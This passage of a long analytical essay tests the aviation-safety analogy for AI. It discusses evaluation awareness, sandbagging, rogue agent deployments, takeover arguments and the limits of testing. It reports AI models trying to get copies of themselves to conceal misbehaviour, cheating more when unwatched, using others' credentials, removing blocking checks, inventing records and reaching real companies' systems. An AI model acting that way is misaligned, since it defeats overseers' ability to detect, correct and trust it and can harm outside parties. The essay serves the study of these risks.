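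If aircraft could behave like that, a good safety record would be much weaker evidence of future safety. Regulators let twin-engined airliners fly farther from airports because years of reliable service were good evidence that they would stay reliable. A system waiting for a chance to misbehave would have an equally good record until it acted.

There is little direct evidence of such waiting in today's models. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Models could sandbag when told to, but the institute found no case of one reasoning about it unprompted. It cautions that its automated monitor could have missed some cases.

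METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

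In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also learned of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught the model to hide them from the people and programs monitoring it instead of removing them. A falling accident rate in aviation doesn't raise this doubt, because aircraft can't learn to hide their defects.

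### LeCun and Russell on the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks this fear comes from misunderstanding intelligence. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not create a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". Stuart Russell and others challenged him on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

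Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose it scores 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it presses a button that disables the person but lowers its own score by *c*, its expected score is 1 − *c*, so it does better by pressing the button whenever *c* is less than *p*. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so even the smallest chance of being switched off is enough. The robot doesn't need to hate anyone or want power to do this, because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal.

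LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In the example, adding safeguards means raising *c*. If the chance of interference is 1 per cent, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling the person is enough to make the robot leave the button alone. Zador added that *c* would be high anyway, because people fight back when attacked.

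Both replies work for the robot as described. But Russell's wider point was that people often fail to write down everything they care about. For example, a penalty for pressing the button would not stop the robot from locking the person out of the kitchen. The factory that dumps its waste in a river that no rule protects has the same problem. Zador's reply also works only if the robot is weak enough for people's resistance to matter.

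LeCun then mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped choosing posts simply to maximise clicks. Russell said this proved his point, since capable people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. He expected mistakes with AI as with any new technology, and recalled that "early jetliners lost wings". The case supports both men, because Facebook's capable engineers set a bad objective and were still able to change it.

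LeCun also proposed building a second AI to restrain the first, arguing that a specialised machine will always beat a general one with similar computing power. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the discriminator has biases too, and that training against a fixed discriminator does not work because the first network settles on one narrow kind of output that the discriminator accepts. The same could happen to an AI system trained against a fixed safety monitor, so the monitor would have to keep improving as well.

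LeCun may well be right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and if so there is no reason to fear that AI will resent people or enjoy ruling them. But Russell's robot shows that harmful subgoals can arise without such a wish. The example does not show how often real systems will develop them, or that builders can't prevent them. LeCun's argument also does not address jailbreaks or reward hacking. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying only to understand how a test was scored.

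### Hijackers and bombers

A defender of the analogy can point out that aviation has had intelligent enemies too. Hijackers seized more than 130 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. In January 1973, American airports began screening every passenger, and hijackings fell sharply. In 1988, a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed a Pan Am jumbo jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and airports tightened their luggage checks.

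Attackers adapted to the security rules. In September 2001, hijackers took over four airliners using small knives, which the rules at the time allowed. Airlines then fitted strong cockpit doors that lock from the inside, designed to stop an attacker in the cabin. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door, which worked as intended, to keep his captain out while he flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

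Hijackings are nevertheless rare today, so repeated improvement can work against people who adapt. But a hijacker has to turn up in person and usually ends up dead or in prison. Even a thousand attempts in a decade would be far fewer than the million tries the two safeguards faced. A program can send prompts all night at little cost, and training can run through huge numbers of attempts without anyone intending harm. Much of aviation security also takes place outside the aircraft, where police and intelligence agencies catch plotters early and the threat of prison deters others, but neither affects a training run.

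### Computer security

Computer security is a closer match, because its attackers can also try millions of times from a distance. Defenders have improved by searching for weaknesses themselves and repairing what they find. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the tests that measure AI agents. The researchers drew up a checklist of eight recurring flaws from past cases of reward hacking and built a system that uses AI agents to look for exploits in a test. They argue that designers should make such tests secure from the start.

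In a few areas, defenders have defeated search almost completely. A common kind of encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The method works because an attacker can't tell from a wrong key how close it was to the right one. Chatbots are harder to protect this way because they have to give useful answers to almost everyone. An attacker can learn that he is getting closer from a partial answer or a change in how the chatbot words its refusal.

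Most software is far less secure than good encryption. Microsoft has released monthly security patches since 2003 and still finds plenty to repair. This record supports a weaker form of the method claim than the airliner's does. Repeated repair can make attacks slower and more expensive, as it did for the systems that the British testers attacked, but the remaining risk never becomes a matter of chance. Businesses tolerate this because most break-ins cost them money but leave them able to install the next patch.

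## Can an AI system be given a test flight?

LeCun's example to TIME of an untested transatlantic jet sounds absurd because manufacturers spend years testing an airliner before it carries passengers. His argument assumes that AI developers can test their systems in a similar way before release. Whether they can depends on what makes aircraft tests work.

### How engineers test an airliner

Long before there is an aircraft to fly, engineers put scale models in wind tunnels. Air does not flow around a small model quite as it flows around a large aircraft, because the air's stickiness, or viscosity, matters more at small sizes. The two flows match if they have the same Reynolds number,

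Re = ρVL/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the aircraft or model, and μ the viscosity. A model one-twentieth the size of the aircraft has one-twentieth of the Reynolds number in the same wind. In the early 1920s, American engineers at Langley in Virginia got round this by building a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and compressing the air to 20 times its normal pressure. That made the air 20 times denser and cancelled out the difference in size. For jets, engineers also have to match the speed of the air relative to the speed of sound, and some modern tunnels manage both by using very cold nitrogen.

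Engine makers fire birds into running engines. Under American rules, the largest engines may lose all their power after taking in a single bird of about 3.6 kilograms, but they must not endanger the aircraft. After taking in several smaller birds, they must still produce at least three-quarters of their thrust. In another test, engineers use an explosive charge to break off a fan blade at full speed. The casing must contain the fragments, and the engine must not catch fire or tear loose from its mountings.

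Engineers test an airframe's strength by bending it with hydraulic jacks. The structure has to carry 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service for three seconds. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 1.54 times the expected load. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times, just short of the requirement, and Airbus had to strengthen it. Both results were within a few per cent of the target, so the engineers had calculated the wings' strength accurately before the tests.

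Test pilots then fly the aircraft with few people on board, at first slowly and at moderate heights, and raise the speed and altitude in small steps. One danger is flutter, in which the airflow and the bending of a wing reinforce each other until the wing shakes itself apart, sometimes within seconds. At each new speed, the crew sets the wing vibrating slightly, and instruments record how quickly the vibration dies away. If the vibration takes longer to die away than at the previous speed, engineers can estimate how much faster the aircraft could go before the vibration would grow. The pilots also fly faster than airlines will be allowed to, which leaves a safety margin for passenger flights.

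### Why the tests predict anything

Engineers can trust a scale model or a few months of test flights because they know the physics that connects the test to real service. They also know the range of conditions the aircraft will meet, since its manual sets limits on speed, altitude and weight. A wing also bends the same way whether or not it is being tested.

A test is much less useful when an aircraft leaves the conditions the test covered. The Lockheed Electra, a propeller airliner, passed its tests, but two Electras broke up in the air in 1959 and 1960, killing 97 people. In the flutter tests, engineers had assumed that the engine mountings were sound. When a mounting was weak, the propeller could wobble in a way that made the wing flutter. Engineers reproduced the fault with a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel, and Lockheed strengthened the mountings. The same test methods could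 find the missed case once engineers suspected it.

Some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a test bench. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while they drove. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

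### What AI developers have instead

Evaluations are the nearest thing AI has to wind-tunnel tests. AI also has scaling laws. In 2023 OpenAI said it had used small models, trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. But we can't infer from a model's skill at predicting text whether it will attack another company's servers when its task is impossible. AI has no formula like the Reynolds number for determining when a small model or a short test will behave like the full system in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats the company's tests as stand-ins for real use, since nobody can test every situation.

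AI systems also lack a clear operating range. A chatbot accepts any text, and an agent with a web browser can reach almost any website. A system built for one job, such as reading chest X-rays from one type of machine, would have a narrower range, and testing it would be much more like testing an aircraft. But people worry about general systems, which companies sell for open-ended use, including jobs nobody has thought of yet.

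A sandbox works like a ground test. Developers can watch dangerous behaviour in it without putting anyone at risk, as long as the sandbox contains the agent. But the agent often deals with imitation websites and invented customers, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect its behaviour. Engineers who tested the Comet in a tank also used water in place of cabin air, but they understood which differences would affect the metal.

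In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack or provoke a system to find its faults. Like the bird and fan-blade tests, it is meant to be harsh. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated auditors, when given plenty of computing power, found that some models had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, or invented records without telling the user. These findings are valuable, but nobody can list the worst things an AI system will meet, whereas regulators can choose the weight of a test bird by looking at the birds that exist.

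Staged release comes closest to a flight-test programme. A company uses a model internally, then gives it to selected customers and later to the public, correcting faults between stages. The model does real work, so developers learn how it behaves in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI described a case that fits the method LeCun has in mind. It had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer when people used it again.

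Flight-test crews can also often see trouble coming. Vibrations that die away more slowly are a sign that the aircraft is getting close to flutter. AI developers have no comparable measure of how close a model is to serious misbehaviour when they give it longer tasks or another million users, so they may find out only after it has gone wrong. Early users may also differ from later ones, because a company choosing its first customers will probably leave out the people most determined to misuse the product.

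### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, studied the problem in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as hiding relevant information from a user. Across more than 180 simulated situations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

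But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test. Models may also learn to suspect tests without developers teaching them about tests. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which a model mentioned being tested reportedly rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

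Models can also spot tests in records of other models' work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions about where each record came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

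The study measures what models can do when asked, so it provides little evidence of how often they think about tests unprompted. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not match what any company's customers do. Every model that judged the records rated Claude's real conversations as more lifelike than those of GPT or Gemini, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this effect of style.

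A model's answers may not reveal that it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the numbers inside six openly available models and found, in all six, a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers did. A company that only reads its models' reasoning could therefore miss signs that they distinguish tests from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues also note that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the tests had become unreliable.

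It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from November 2026, reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. In some experiments, changing a model's awareness altered its behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test made little difference to the answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and rules to follow. The models' obedience differed by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether they were told that someone might be monitoring them.

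*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' behavior in a test and in real use. It examined whether they respected warnings they came across during long tasks. All six behaved worse in the test, although the researchers had expected that they might behave better. According to Infobae, success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test than in similar situations taken from the records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

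The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because ignoring a suspicious warning looked like the right answer. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, the results changed little. Telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

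Real use was safer than the test in this case, which is reassuring. But the tests matched real situations only approximately, and a test that can be wrong by 37 points in an unexpected direction is a poor basis for certification. The next model may also react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. With the line, cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. This was a few days' work on one artificial situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But someone who saw only the 7 per cent figure would have thought the newer model far more honest than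 it was.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same problem. An investigating system with access to the model's internal workings reviewed records of automated audits, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives almost no idea whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

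Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds scenarios from records of real work inside the company, but does not consider better tests enough on their own. OpenAI has also found that a setting that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Wind tunnels don't have this problem, because a better aircraft does not make them less accurate.

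### Tests that were not contained

An obvious way to make a test realistic is to give the AI system real tools and a real internet connection, but this makes accidents more dangerous. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI's, reached the systems of real companies during tests. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, stresses that the companies whose systems were reached had never agreed to take part, and that a person could switch off the safeguards meant to prevent such access.

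Flight tests can kill, but the crew have volunteered, and they usually fly where a crash would hurt few other people. Testers can make a flight fully realistic without endangering more strangers, because they can fly in real air over an empty desert. The internet has no comparable place to test an AI agent. An agent in a sealed imitation of the internet may notice that it isn't real, and an agent with access to the real internet may harm people outside the test.

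These two problems can combine. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A model that has met thousands of imitation companies during training and testing might also mistake a real company for another imitation and attack it, even if the model would never knowingly attack anyone. Better containment, LeCun's remedy, would have prevented these incidents, but it would not help developers find out how a model behaves without it.

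### Three billion clean hours

Suppose developers could build a test that no model recognised. They would still have to decide how many trials were enough. The arithmetic is the same as for the Shuttle's 135 flights. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

p = 3/n

This "rule of three" works well for modest targets. Three million trials without a failure would show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations, and a large company could run that many quickly.

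Testing works badly for the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that an airliner meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, the world's airlines together fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so even they would need 30 years. A failure during that time would make the target harder to reach, and after any substantial repair, it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

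Two NASA engineers studied this problem when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked whether engineers could take a shortcut by plotting how reliability improved with each repair in the usual cycle of testing and repair, then extending the line. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth.

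That much progress would have made anyone watching confident in the method. But each remaining fault was rarer than the last and took longer to find. If the trend continued to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, as Butler and Finelli assumed, the last fault that engineers needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Testing and repair can make a bad system good fairly quickly, but they cannot show within a human lifetime that it is safe enough to carry passengers.

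The software equivalent of fitting independent engines would be to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

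Testing may not reveal this, either. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose a shared mistake makes them fail together once in ten million hours instead. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would think the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

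Aviation therefore depends heavily on knowing what is inside the machine. For the most critical flight software, engineers must trace the code to written requirements, review it and test each decision it can make. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should also design aircraft computers to be easy to analyse, with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability, because those methods had not produced results that deserved confidence. These practices give engineers reasons for confidence that testing cannot provide, though they do not yield a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

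AI developers have much less evidence to add to their test results. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers in a neural network to meet requirements, so developers can't trace the numbers back to any, and researchers can explain only fragments of what the numbers do. LeCun's planner might be easier to check than a language model because engineers could keep its guardrails small and separate, but its world model would still be a large network trained on data.

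### A million test flights at once

A defender of the analogy can reply that Butler and Finelli were thinking about aircraft, which are expensive, while software is cheap to copy. A company could run a million copies of an AI agent at once and complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. Butler and Finelli partly support this reply, because they accept that testing works for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. For a system that handles one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, they calculate an expected test time of 16 days.

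The reply is right about the number of trials, but the rule of three also requires the trials to be a fair sample of real use. Let q be the share of real use that the tests leave out. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − q) × (rate in tested situations) + q × (rate in untested situations)

Suppose the tests leave out 1 per cent of real uses, and the system fails in one of every 1,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, even if it never fails anywhere else. A billion more tests of the other 99 per cent would neither lower that rate nor reveal it. A million copies doing the same few tasks would mostly repeat the same evidence.

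Evaluation awareness reduces the value of the trials further. If a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 20 per cent are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Provided those tests are otherwise a fair sample, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to 15/n. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough to set a limit.

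The best way to avoid both problems is to draw the tests from real use. The blogger ngloverr writes that OpenAI replays 1.3 million real conversations, with identifying details removed, through a new model before releasing it, and that models almost never detect that they are being tested. If all 1.3 million went well, the failure rate for that kind of conversation would probably be below one in 430,000. That is a good result, but a service with a billion such conversations a day could still fail in about 2,300 of them.

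Replaying works less well for agents, because their actions change what happens next. If a new model opens a different file or sends a different email, the old record does not show how the computer or the recipient would have responded. Someone has to simulate the response, and Infobae reports that inconsistencies in simulated responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some long tasks are also hard to speed up. If an agent spends a month on a project with human colleagues, a faithful test needs people who reply at their usual pace, and a company cannot copy those people to run the test a million times.

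## What if a failure is too large to learn from?

After the Comet crashes, de Havilland still had a factory, the Royal Aircraft Establishment still had its engineers, and travellers could use other aircraft during the inquiry. Critics of the aviation analogy fear that a very capable AI system might cause an unbounded failure, one that kills the people who would have learned from it or takes away their power to correct it.

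### One try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known version of this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a supplement to the book that divides AI development into the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or stop people from correcting it, and the time after. Researchers have to align AI in the first period with methods that will still work in the second, under conditions they could not test. They get only one try, because if their methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them.

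The argument holds even if alignment isn't especially hard. Suppose the methods that worked on the last weak model need only a small correction for the first powerful one. An aircraft manufacturer would learn about such a problem from a test flight or an accident and fix it, but the builders of the AI system might lose control of it before they learned that anything needed fixing.

The book's conclusion depends on other claims, which *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises: training will give a superintelligence goals of its own, intelligence will not make those goals kinder, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without people in the way. If one of these claims is wrong, the first superintelligence may be harmless, and one try may be enough.

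*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) compares the problem to the loss of a space probe. In August 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. A leaking valve is a routine repair on the ground, but nobody could reach this one to fix it.

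The probe could not be repaired, but NASA survived the loss and flew copies of some of the probe's instruments to Mars a few years later. For the comparison to work, a failed superintelligence would also have to destroy the equivalent of NASA, the people who built it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before it. A reader's comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's view that "we can get a lot of feedback about what works" from ordinary research and development. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. The 1969 Moon landing had to work on the first try, but NASA had rehearsed for it on earlier flights.

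The dispute is mostly about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to powerful ones. Experiments on weak systems can't fully reproduce conditions in which the system could win a conflict with people. A system that behaves well only while watched, or only while it would lose, could pass every such experiment. But *A Non-Review* allows that a system might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success, because it expects more powerful rivals to replace it. If systems did act at those odds, nine out of ten attempts would fail and give people a warning. The essay adds that a system with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a new situation, so surviving the earlier attempts would not prove that the safeguards work.

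Yudkowsky and LeCun argued about some of this on Twitter in the spring of 2023. LeCun's fallback argument was that people would not deploy systems they could not make safe. His argument does not cover the case that most worries Yudkowsky, in which builders wrongly think they have made a system safe. De Havilland and BOAC made that mistake when they returned the Comet to service in March 1954.

LeCun also pointed to corporations, which can do far more than any one person and which people control through law. Yudkowsky replied that having more people helps much more in a fight with spears than in a contest of thinking. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of players from around the world who chose their moves together. Controlling corporations may therefore be poor practice for controlling something that out-thinks everyone in them. But much of a company's power comes from physical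 work, such as building factories and moving goods, where numbers help more and which an AI system could not do by cleverness alone. Corporate law also took a long time to develop, and the East India Company ruled much of India before the British government took over in 1858.

### Large, correlated and irreversible harm

Failures can do enormous harm without stopping people from learning from them. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but they happen one at a time, and engineers keep making cars safer.

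Many machines can also fail together without doing lasting harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. This was a common-cause failure, but technicians identified the cause within hours and repaired most of the machines within days.

AI systems are prone to failures too large to learn from because a company may run millions of copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each year, giving engineers a steady supply of small failures to study. If they all share one fault that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, the average is still ten failures a year, but typically none will fail for decades and then all 1,000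 will fail at once. Identical copies make a repair easy to distribute, as they did for the Comet, but they also mean fewer small accidents to show that a repair is needed.

Even if all 1,000 systems failed, people could recover if they could switch the systems off and manage without them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on the same model, and OpenAI stopped them. A correlated failure becomes irreversible if the copies can prevent people from shutting them down, or if they do damage that spreads before anyone can repair it, for instance by releasing a deadly virus.

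Every fatal crash is irreversible for its victims, but the method claim depends on whether enough people survive with the freedom and the means to change the next machine. They could lose that freedom without anyone dying if companies and governments handed so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Such a failure would leave no wreckage to examine and might have no clear date.

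### The Munk Debate

In a Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat", Tegmark and Bengio faced LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Tegmark centred his case on the size of a possible failure. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary, he compared the growing power of technology to a growing blast radius. A person with a rock can kill a few others, a bomb can kill many more, and nuclear and biological weapons could kill millions. Tegmark accepted that people can make weaker technologies safe by refining them, but he denied that this would work for superhuman AI, because a single mistake could be the last.

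The history of weapons supports Tegmark's point about learning, though it doesn't show that AI will be as dangerous as he fears. Nobody can improve nuclear safety by studying the aftermath of several full-scale nuclear wars, so the nuclear powers have had to learn from false alarms, accidents and near misses. They have avoided such a war since 1945, which shows that it is possible to learn without the worst accident, though a few of the false alarms came uncomfortably close to causing it.

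Bengio's case rested more on uncertainty. He told The Hub before the debate that researchers might find the missing ingredients of human-level AI in a few years or need decades, and asked, "can we take a chance?" He would worry even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because society reacts slowly, as it has to climate change. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, he argued on stage that LeCun must think there was a safety problem, since LeCun was proposing solutions to it.

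LeCun called the risk "negligible". His position is closer to Bengio's than it sounds, because LeCun was describing the risk after engineers have done their work, while Bengio was explaining why they need to do it. Similarly, a passenger can reasonably call the risk of an engine failure negligible, but mechanics still have to inspect the engine.

The speakers still disagreed widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark's own estimate of the AI risk, as von Wendt understood it, was above 10 per cent. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put it at 10 to 50 per cent, but Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure came from a show of hands among researchers at a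 workshop and was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not human extinction.

The audience's support for the motion fell only from 67 per cent to 64 per cent. The voting system broke down and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so even that small change may be noise.

### When failures become rarer but worse

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of failures. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose builders produce one generation of AI after another. The chance of a serious failure is 20 per cent in the first generation, and refinement halves it each time. Let *f*ₙ be the chance of a serious failure in generation *n*, and *u*ₙ the share of such failures that are unrecoverable. The risk of ruin in that generation is *f*ₙ × *u*ₙ, and the total risk over all generations is

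1 − (1 − *f*₁*u*₁)(1 − *f*₂*u*₂)(1 − *f*₃*u*₃)…

In the first version, 10 per cent of failures are unrecoverable in every generation. In the second, the share starts at 1 per cent and quadruples each generation until it reaches 100 per cent, because more powerful systems do more damage when they fail.

| Generation | Chance of serious failure | Risk of ruin, share fixed at 10% | Growing unrecoverable share | Risk of ruin, growing share |
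|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 64% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.13% | 100% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 0.63% | 0.06% | 100% | 0.63% |
| All generations | | about 4% | | about 5% |

If the share is fixed, each generation is safer than the last, and half of the total risk comes from the first. If the share grows, the first generation is ten times safer than it is with a fixed share, but the risk doubles with each generation until the fourth. Refinement lowers the risk per generation only while failures become rarer faster than they become worse.

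The accident record would look the same in both versions, because it shows how often systems fail and not how much harm the next failure could do. There is also a 68 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) that the first three generations would pass without a serious failure. If that happened, builders in the second version would reach the most dangerous generation without having seen one.

Faster refinement helps a great deal. If the chance of failure fell to a quarter each generation instead of a half, the total risk in the second version would be about 0.9 per cent. But from the fifth generation on, nobody survives a serious failure to learn from it, so any further improvement has to come from near misses, tests and theory. If those failed to lower the chance of failure from 1.25 per cent, another 20 generations would add a risk of about 22 per cent.

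### Gradual or abrupt?

LeCun would reject the growing share in the second version, or at least how fast it grows. He expects gradual progress and told the Toronto audience it would start with a system about as smart as a mouse. Early failures would then be small and instructive. In Seoul, according to 박, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know.

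This is a serious reply, and engineers made jets safe this way. If the unrecoverable share only doubled each generation, each generation's risk of ruin would stay at 0.2 per cent for seven generations and then fall, adding up to about 1.7 per cent. Smaller steps would also give builders more chances to learn what goes wrong.

But a mouse-level system can't show every fault that a human-level system might have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read a research paper about their own test and made plans based on how they thought the scorer worked. Testing a system too simple to read could not have revealed that problem.

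Capability can also grow gradually while its consequences change suddenly. An AI system's hacking ability could improve smoothly for years before the system could copy itself out of its data centre, and people watching only for escapes would see no change until it did. Gradual improvement gives a warning only if people measure the right ability and know roughly how much of it is dangerous.

LeCun has called a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes far beyond human intelligence almost at once, "utterly impossible". Even if he is right, the change could still take much less than several decades. People need time to understand a failure. OpenAI took about two months to grasp what its agents were doing on their message board. If a much more capable model could arrive during such a delay, AI would be improving too fast for people to learn from its failures, even if progress were smooth.

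Several kinds of evidence would favour LeCun's view:

- Each new model fails in ways that milder failures of the previous one had foreshadowed.
- Forecasts based on older models correctly predict what new ones can do.
- Safety methods keep working from one generation to the next with only small changes.

Growth would look more abrupt if a single release brought dangerous abilities that earlier tests showed no sign of, if familiar safeguards suddenly stopped working, or if AI systems took over enough AI research to sharply shorten the time between generations.

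The evidence so far is mixed. The safety treatments that Claude developed still worked on larger models, which suggests that some lessons carry over. The Hugging Face attack also came after weeks of smaller warnings, though OpenAI misread them. But Peralice's tentative experiment suggests that some lessons don't carry over. A line identifying a test barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 but made Fable 5.2 cheat much less, so a testing method that worked fairly well on 5.1 would have been badly misleading on 5.2.

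### Could society contain it?

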